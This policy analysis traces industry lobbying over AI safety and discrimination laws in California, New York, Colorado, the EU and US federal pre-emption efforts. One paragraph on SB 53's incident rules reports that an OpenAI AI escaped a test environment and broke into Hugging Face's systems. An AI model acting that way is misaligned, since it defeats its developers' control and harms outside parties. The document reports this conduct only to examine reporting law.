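The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The chamber had made a similar complaint, that the size threshold would leave cheap but harmful models unchecked. Many other people had also written to Newsom, so the similarity doesn't show that the associations changed his mind.

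Wiener responded that Newsom's office should have raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) counted more than 70 academics, several unions and 77% of California voters among its supporters.

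Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, a new bill that relied on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a basic report for each model. All developers above the threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days.

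Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener and his colleagues cut the bill further during 2025 in response to "opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and added a clause pre-empting local rules on the largest models.

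Another change narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause actual harm, so a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Since nobody was hurt, California's law probably did not require a report, unless the model's conduct met a separate test for deceiving its developer. SB 1047's broader definition included a critical failure of a developer's controls, so it would have been more likely to cover the breach.

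In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes but said they would oppose the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and more flexibility on incident reports, and they objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The $1 million was the maximum fine, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

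The chamber and its two partners also complained that SB 53 exempted small companies from most of its duties. They pointed out that small developers can build powerful models, and the governor's experts agreed. The associations said they had taken the same view in 2024, but that year they put much more stress on harm to small firms. Any legislator would find it hard to satisfy both objections, because including small developers imposes costs on them and exempting them may leave a dangerous model uncovered.

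Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so the veto delayed binding duties by about a year. Losing the audits and the release ban will probably matter more than the delay, because neither has a start date.

### The start-up campaign against the RAISE Act

In New York, the most active opponent was the American Innovators Network, which launched in April 2025 to represent what it calls "Little Tech". According to Axios (2025), its founding partners included two large start-up investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. The network's later *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* lists Scale AI as a partner. The investors have an interest in start-ups' success, but their interests are wider than a typical small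 firm's because they may also own shares in companies that train large models, or expect to.

New York Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It required large developers to write a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Large developers were those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

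The network's appeal to New Yorkers, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that early-stage start-ups "could be forced to shut down" over unclear violations. Very few early-stage start-ups have spent the $100 million on training that would bring them under the act. The appeal referred to several bills, and others might have covered smaller firms, but a reader would easily conclude that the RAISE Act did. The network had taken the same approach in a memo quoted in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), where it said that "these bills go far beyond targeted oversight".

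The network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through online petitions, social media and community outreach. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, and some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Although the network had to persuade only the governor, and not a state's voters, it spent much less than companies raised for Proposition 22.

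Older associations opposed the bill too. In *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the R Street Institute (2025) published a joint letter asking legislators to regulate specific misuses of AI instead of the underlying models. Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association were among the signatories. NetChoice argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that forcing companies to publish safety information might violate their freedom of speech. The AI Alliance, which speaks for developers of open models, argued that the computing power used in training is a poor measure of risk. That is partly right, because training methods become more efficient and a fixed threshold will eventually miss some capable models. But this is a reason to update the threshold, whereas the alliance asked legislators not to move forward with the bill.

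Bores says he sent drafts to the companies that the bill would cover, and that some of them gave detailed comments. He says venture capital groups in California declined to suggest changes and then paid for a campaign against the bill. He compared their methods to those of tobacco and oil companies. The network did not answer Transformer's questions. If his account is accurate, some of the companies that would have to comply with the bill were more willing to negotiate than investors whose start-ups mostly would not have to comply.

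### How New York rewrote the law

New York's governor can sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes that they will pass the following year. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In her signing memo, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the revised version on 27 March 2026.

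Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the original law with the revision. Legislators removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Cooley also lists annual audits and special whistleblower protections as removed, though legislators may have dropped these before the June 2025 vote. The revision added requirements that large developers register with the state and help pay for a new office to oversee them. That office can write further rules, which California's law doesn't allow its own agency to do.

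| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that meet its computing and cost thresholds | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
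| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Replaced | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The new revenue test did little for ordinary start-ups, which the original law already exempted. It mainly helps companies that have raised enough money to train a very large model but do not yet have much revenue. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, which probably fell under the original law despite having no revenue. Under the revised law, such a company has only the basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each model and reporting incidents.

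Cooley advises companies that fine-tune the most advanced models to check whether New York's revised law covers them, because the law counts computing power used for fine-tuning and no longer has a cost threshold. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. If New York interprets its similar definition the same way, the start-up with $5 million to spend will remain far below the computing-power threshold.

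After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill, the American Innovators Network changed its tone. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its director, Vanessa Day, said that the group shared the law's aim of making AI more transparent and appreciated the governor's amendments, but she still objected to a "growing patchwork" of state rules. Bores also claimed victory, calling the law the strongest of its kind in the country in *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Hochul's office. By then Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had chosen Bores as its first target in a congressional race (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*).

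The revision reduced the conflict between state laws by copying most of California's definitions and disclosure duties, but some differences remain. Developers have three days to report a serious incident in New York and 15 in California, and Illinois will also require independent audits from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer can comply in all three states by following the strictest rule on each point, at some extra cost. Small firms mostly have nothing to file. Even so, guests at a June 2026 discussion that the network sponsored warned that flawed rules would hand the industry to its largest companies (Axios (2026)).

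New York has opened its registration website, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Developers and start-ups that disagreed

Anthropic, which would have had to comply with all three measures, took a different position from the associations. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, praised it.

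Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly. It told legislators that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Congress agreed on one. It said the bill would require what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. This argument also suits Anthropic commercially, because a company that already publishes safety frameworks spends little to comply and gains if its rivals must do the same. Anthropic did not support every kind of rule, and had criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

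Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had adopted similar practices, according to Anthropic's letter, but none of them is on the official list of SB 53's supporters. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, to which Google belongs, opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. A trade association may oppose a bill more strongly than some of its members would because it has to satisfy those with the strongest objections, or members may let the association argue for an unpopular position so that they don't have to. The public record does not show which explanation applies to Google.

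Start-ups were also divided. Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion, which develop or use AI, supported SB 1047, according to the bill's sponsors, and Transformer reports that some start-ups and investors backed the RAISE Act. A group funded by venture capital therefore could not accurately claim to speak for all of "Little Tech". More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also supported SB 1047, some of them against their employer's position. Unlike the ride-hailing drivers, these employees have scarce skills and could probably find another job quickly.

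### Why unions backed the bills

SAG-AFTRA, the union of Hollywood actors, took no part in the campaign for SB 1047 while the bill was in the legislature, but wrote to Newsom on 9 September 2024 asking him to sign it. The union's lobbyist, Shane Gusman, pointed to fake pornographic images of its members made with AI, which SB 1047 would not have prevented. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told Variety that members had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI" and that basic safety measures for the most powerful systems made sense. SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, also signed a letter with J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda and other Hollywood figures, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

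That month, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two other AI bills that the union supported. Both concerned the use of AI in entertainment, where the union had an obvious claim to be heard. Its support did not persuade him to sign the bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

The service employees' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the state's labour federation also supported SB 1047. They broadened the sponsors' coalition beyond AI research, much as barrier suppliers and land title companies had broadened the chamber's coalition. All of these groups except UFCW also registered support for SB 53. In New York, labour groups supported the RAISE Act.

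Part of SB 53 concerns labour directly. The law provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the body that will design it. That body must consider how the project could give priority to existing public-sector workers, many of whom belong to SEIU. This benefit is modest and depends on future funding, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the unions supported the bill.

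The Iron Workers' members can expect work from new data centres. Neither California bill limited construction, so the union could support safety duties for AI developers without putting those jobs at obvious risk.

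## Postponing AI laws already passed in Colorado and the European Union

Companies that fail to stop a law can still try to postpone it. Colorado and the European Union both adopted broad AI laws in 2024, and legislators in both places then delayed the main duties. Colorado later repealed much of its law. Both laws put duties on organisations that use AI in important decisions about people. Some of these organisations joined technology companies in asking for more time, while unions mostly opposed a delay. The European law also includes a safety rule for developers, which kept its original start date.

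### What the Colorado AI Act required

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as people's jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The law required the developers of these systems and "deployers", the organisations that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This occurs when a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of traits such as race, age or disability.

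Under the Colorado law, a hospital that bought AI software to rank job applicants would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's effects every year and tell applicants that it was using AI. The developer would have had to give the hospital documents about the software. Rejected applicants could have asked for an explanation, corrected their data and appealed. If the hospital discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

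The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that fines could reach $20,000 per violation. A hospital that failed to notify 100 applicants might have faced a $2 million penalty if a court counted each applicant as a separate violation. But a company could defend itself by showing that it had followed a recognised risk framework and had found and fixed the problem on its own. Such frameworks already existed, so companies in Colorado did not have to wait for new technical standards.

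### Who asked for more time

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Later in May 2024, 16 organisations supported this request in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They included TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which all fought California's SB 1047 that year. Associations of lenders and payment companies and the Colorado Hospital Association also signed. The groups complained that the legislature had passed the bill in less than four weeks, and that Colorado stood alone because Connecticut had failed to pass a similar one. At that stage they mainly wanted to change the law's content, and wrote that a later start would not reduce the risk to businesses.

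Requests for delay became more common as the start date approached. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress asked a state task force to recommend a delay "at a minimum". In August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wanted a delay until at least 2027. The lobbying group ALEC Action, NetChoice and several free-market think tanks asked for a "brief pause" in a letter that TechFreedom (2025) published.

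Polis' press secretary told Kiowa County Press that small businesses, school districts, colleges and hospitals also strongly supported a delay. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote to legislators that the law could drive away jobs and would cost millions of dollars to implement, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025). These allies gave technology companies local support, and many had their own reason to want a delay because they would have had to carry out the assessments. The state government also had a reason to want a delay, because its budget director expected the act to cost it between $2.5 million and $5 million a year, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

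The Colorado AFL-CIO, the teachers' union AFT-Colorado and Teamsters Local 455 joined the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and other groups in defending the act in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). AFT-Colorado and school districts thus disagreed about a law that would have covered decisions about both students and staff. Data centres were the subject of a separate Colorado bill, which failed.

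In May 2025, with hours left in the regular session, Polis and other leading Democrats asked legislators to postpone the act until January 2027, The Denver Gazette reported. Representative Brianna Titone, who supported the law, blocked the proposal with a late-night filibuster.

### The 2025 special session

That August, Polis called a special session to close a $750 million gap in the state budget and added the AI act to its agenda. Legislators introduced four competing bills on the act. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios count cited by the legal commentator Michael Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon and some large health care companies each hired several.

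The main bill, from Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, proposed a simpler law built around disclosure. The Colorado AFL-CIO says it put this idea forward with 50 other organisations, so the act's defenders were willing to give up some of its requirements. Negotiators seemed to have a deal by the Sunday night. Rodriguez had offered a three-month delay and dropped a requirement to tell people which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced a decision about them. The Consumer Technology Association had said that requirement might be technically impossible to meet.

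The deal collapsed by Monday morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and deployers "jointly and severally" liable, meaning that either could have to pay the full amount for a violation both had contributed to. If a hospital were 80% responsible for $100,000 of liability and the developer of its software 20% responsible, the developer might have to pay all of it and then try to recover $80,000 from the hospital. The bill had protected companies from this in some circumstances, but Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate. According to Simon, Rodriguez then tried to save the deal by withdrawing the liability provision, but it was too late.

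Liability divided technology companies from some of their allies. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labour, educators and consumer groups had agreed on a compromise, and that only big technology companies had refused. He was a party to the dispute, but the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, also told reporters that the deal "fell short" (Kiowa County Press). A hospital has good reason to accept joint liability, because the company that made the software would share the cost. Rodriguez exaggerated how united business was. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the delay, and the Colorado AFL-CIO lists the chamber among the compromise's opponents, along with Google, Amazon, the US Chamber of Commerce and Workday, which sells software for managing staff. The federation also blamed Polis in *Saboteur*, accusing his administration of attaching an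 inflated cost estimate to the bill.

Rodriguez cut his bill down so that it only moved the AI law's start date to 30 June 2026. It passed the Senate by 29 votes to 3 and the House by 48 to 14, according to The Colorado Sun. Democrats cast 15 of the 17 votes against it, and many of them objected to any delay. Titone had sponsored the bill but withdrew her name in protest.

Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay, so the failure of the deal added only about two months. Simon concluded that the companies had gained little, because every duty in the act had survived, and thought the law had become hard to undo. But *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) correctly warned that the companies had gained another legislative session in which to weaken or repeal it.

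### Repeal and replacement in 2026

A working group that included legislators and staff of the governor and attorney general drafted a replacement, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored the resulting bill, SB 26-189, which Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) described as an attempt to appease the technology industry. The bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

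Under the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people when a system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can correct factual errors and ask for a review by someone with authority to overrule the system, though deployers must offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable". Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its limitations are.

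Colorado's legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessment and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objected to the loss of safety and testing requirements. Luitel, who builds compliance programmes for a living, answered in *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules* (2026) that the legislature had kept the rights an ordinary person can use. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision and usually cannot tell whether the software treats a whole group unfairly. A company can find out by comparing results for many applicants, which the annual assessment would have encouraged.

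Legislators also settled liability largely in developers' favour. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, courts hearing discrimination lawsuits will divide responsibility by fault, and developers will be liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to. The developer in the hospital example would owe $20,000 instead of possibly $100,000.

The rewrite had other causes besides lobbying. Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had wanted changes since 2024. In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn the original act, and the US Justice Department joined its side during a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to postpone its own rules. Still, both sides agree that technology companies rejected the August 2025 compromise. If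 they had accepted it, a simplified law would probably have come into force in the first half of 2026.

The lawsuit may also delay the new law in practice. xAI and the state agreed to a court order that temporarily stops the attorney general from enforcing either law. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask the court to block the new law, and the attorney general can never act on violations that occur earlier than 14 days after the court decides. If the state adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI files on 29 January and the judge takes 90 days, the attorney general could never act on violations from before the middle of May.

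The attorney general has until 1 January to finish these rules, the same day companies must start complying. Luitel compares this to giving builders a final building code in December and expecting them to follow it in January. The complaint is fair, because the rules will determine what a notice must contain and what counts as a proper human review. In October 2026, technology, banking and other business groups raised the tight timetable with the attorney general, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. However, some of the time pressure comes from the two years legislators and lobbyists spent renegotiating the law.

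### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Its rules for high-risk systems resemble Colorado's original law but go further. They cover AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, evaluating staff, education, credit and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before selling such a system, a provider must assess and reduce the risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and check that it is accurate and secure. The provider must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Employers that use a high-risk system must tell their workers and assign a competent person to oversee it.

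The act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These developers must document each model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

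### The "stop the clock" appeals

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They asked it to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The European branch of the Computer and Communications Industry Association had called for a pause the month before, and American technology companies also wanted more time. Many of the European manufacturers and airlines behind the letter had their own reasons to sign, because they would have had to comply with the high-risk rules themselves.

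Civil society groups urged the Commission to keep to the timetable, and at first it did. A spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

Four months later the Commission changed its mind and proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was published on 19 November as part of a larger package to simplify digital laws. Under the proposal, the duties would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, six months later for systems in sensitive areas and twelve months later for those in products. Even if the guidance was still not ready, the duties would start in December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. In a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027 after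 Big Tech pushback* (2025), a Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation".

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree before the original rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Talks failed in late April, but the two reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

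The final regulation replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, the latest the Commission had proposed. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

| Duty | Old start date | New start date | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colorado** | | | |
| Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027, in a narrower form | 11 |
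| Reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments | 1 February 2026 | None (repealed) | – |
| **European Union** | | | |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 |
| High-risk systems in machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, under a separate law | 12 |
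| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 0 |
| National test environments for AI, which governments must set up | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 0 |
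| Original list of banned uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 0 |

The duties for products were due to start in August 2027, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes, so their delay is 12 months. Some official statements give August 2026 as the old date for all high-risk systems, which would make the delay for products 24 months.

Europe's safety rule for developers stayed on schedule, although the July letter had asked for a pause there too. Legislators tightened the act by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. They also weakened a requirement, in force since February 2025, that companies ensure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support that understanding.

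For some systems, the postponement will last much longer than the table shows. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. For example, a company that first sells a program for screening job applications in October 2027 would have had to comply before that sale under the old timetable. Now it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without complying, because the exemption covers every later copy of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

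### The exemption for machinery

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which brings together national union federations, opposed the Digital Omnibus from the start. Its *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* called the wider package "the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history" and objected to weaker rules for AI at work. After the May agreement, ETUC deputy general secretary Isabelle Schömann said that the workplace was in the high-risk category for good reasons and that worker protections had to stay (Estonian Trade Union Confederation, *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, 2026).

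The ETUC was especially concerned about machinery. Legislators removed it from the act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into a separate law on machine safety. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article by two ETUC officials in Social Europe, illustrates the danger with a forklift truck. An AI system is supposed to brake when somebody steps into the truck's path, but it fails to recognise the person, and no record shows why.

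They describe the time until August 2028 as a two-year limbo. But the AI Act would not have applied to new forklifts before August 2027, so the change delays workers' protection by one year if the Commission meets its deadline. The greater risk is that the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones. The officials also feared that legislators would narrow the definition of a safety component. The final text excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger people, so an emergency brake should still count as a safety component.

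The ETUC officials say the exemption followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. AI Law Wiki, a weaker source, also mentions lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The regulation's stated reason is that the AI Act and machinery safety law might overlap. But lifts, toys and medical devices also have their own safety laws, and legislators kept them under the AI Act while letting the Commission remove specific overlaps later. Overlap alone therefore does not explain why machinery makers got a broader exemption, which makes the unions' explanation more plausible.

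The union federation industriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to Arba Kokalari, a member of the European Parliament who was negotiating the text, to oppose weaker safeguards. Some of these workers' employers make machines, so the federation might have sided with the companies and accepted lighter rules in the hope of protecting jobs, as the tobacco workers' union did in the 1980s. But its members also work beside these machines, so they would be the ones injured if the AI failed.

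### Did Europe need the extra time?

European Union legislators justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and unready national authorities. The act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate and robust, and a standard spells out how to test this. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish by April 2025 but were still writing drafts when the Commission proposed the delay. Many governments had also missed the deadline to appoint authorities to supervise companies.

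Companies could have complied without the standards, because they are voluntary. Most providers of systems in sensitive areas check their own compliance, so they could have devised their own tests and documented the results. This would have cost more, and they might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. Compliance was harder for some biometric systems, because without standards their providers need approval from an outside assessor, and few assessors were ready. Some delay would probably have happened anyway, if only because several countries had nobody to enforce the rules.

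Costs to small firms are a weaker argument for postponing the duties for everyone. The regulation directly helps small companies, and some slightly larger ones, by letting them file simpler documents, while a general delay also helps large companies. In *The Digital Omnibus*, Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, expects large American providers to gain the most. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, welcomed less paperwork but warned against lowering the act's existing safeguards.

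It is unclear how much the companies' appeals contributed. The standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission refused to delay the rules, so their lateness alone does not explain why it changed its mind by November. Officials may have lost hope that the standards would arrive in time. They were also under pressure from European companies, American technology companies and the US government. The Commission's handling of general-purpose models suggests that having guidance ready mattered. The same companies asked it to postpone the duties for those models, but it had published a code of practice for developers in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began, and it kept to the date.

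The lack of standards in the EU might have forced some delay even without lobbying. But it does not explain why the duties cannot start early if the standards are ready, or why machinery makers got a separate exemption. The case for delay was weaker in Colorado, because companies there already had recognised frameworks to follow and the 2024 act did not require the attorney general to write any rules before it took effect.

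## The campaign to stop US states from regulating AI

Colorado's law, the subject of two years of lobbying, was one of many state AI laws. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress could pre-empt state AI laws all at once, and technology companies and their associations have been asking it to do so since 2025. Some construction unions work with the same companies to protect data-centre projects, but the unions that took a public position on pre-emption opposed it.

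### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws on AI or on automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter from civil rights and consumer groups, called the clause "sweeping". The clause would have blocked Colorado's AI act and the developer safety rules that California and New York were then debating, without putting a federal rule in their place.

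The House version of the ban had two exceptions, according to the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*. The federation thought the first was too narrow to save any real safeguard. The second spared state laws that carry criminal penalties, so a state that wanted hospitals to explain how software assigns nurses to patients would have had to make it a crime to fail to do so. Nurses could not have enforced such a law themselves, and few prosecutors would have made it a priority.

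The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, pointed out that every state relies on this money. The Senate probably linked the two because its rules limit this kind of bill to budget matters.

At the end of June, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed a compromise that cut the ban to five years. Calemine (2025), writing to senators for the AFL-CIO, called it "dangerously worse" because it would also have blocked common law claims, such as negligence, if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. People injured by a faulty AI system might have lost a right to sue that long predates AI laws. The West Coast dockworkers' union objected that the new version would still stop every state from protecting workers against automation (ILWU, 2025).

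On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to pre-emption, because at least one of the compromise's two sponsors must have voted to remove it. Supporters of pre-emption tried again within months.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often attach clauses to it that might fail on their own. In autumn 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried to attach a clause blocking state AI regulation. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a joint letter from more than 100 groups and individuals, describes the proposal as nearly identical to the first ban. State legislators and attorneys general objected, and the bill text published on 7 December left it out.

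Four days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, and the order itself blocked none, but such lawsuits can delay a law, as one did in Colorado.

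The White House also intervened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, had proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The letter apparently did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who in June gave him 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting senator. He plans to bring the bill back.

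In March the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that "impose undue burdens" on companies, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards instead of creating a new AI regulator, HR Dive reported. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to pre-empt state law.

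### A three-year bar with federal duties attached

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year pre-emption of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, hire licensed outside auditors, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

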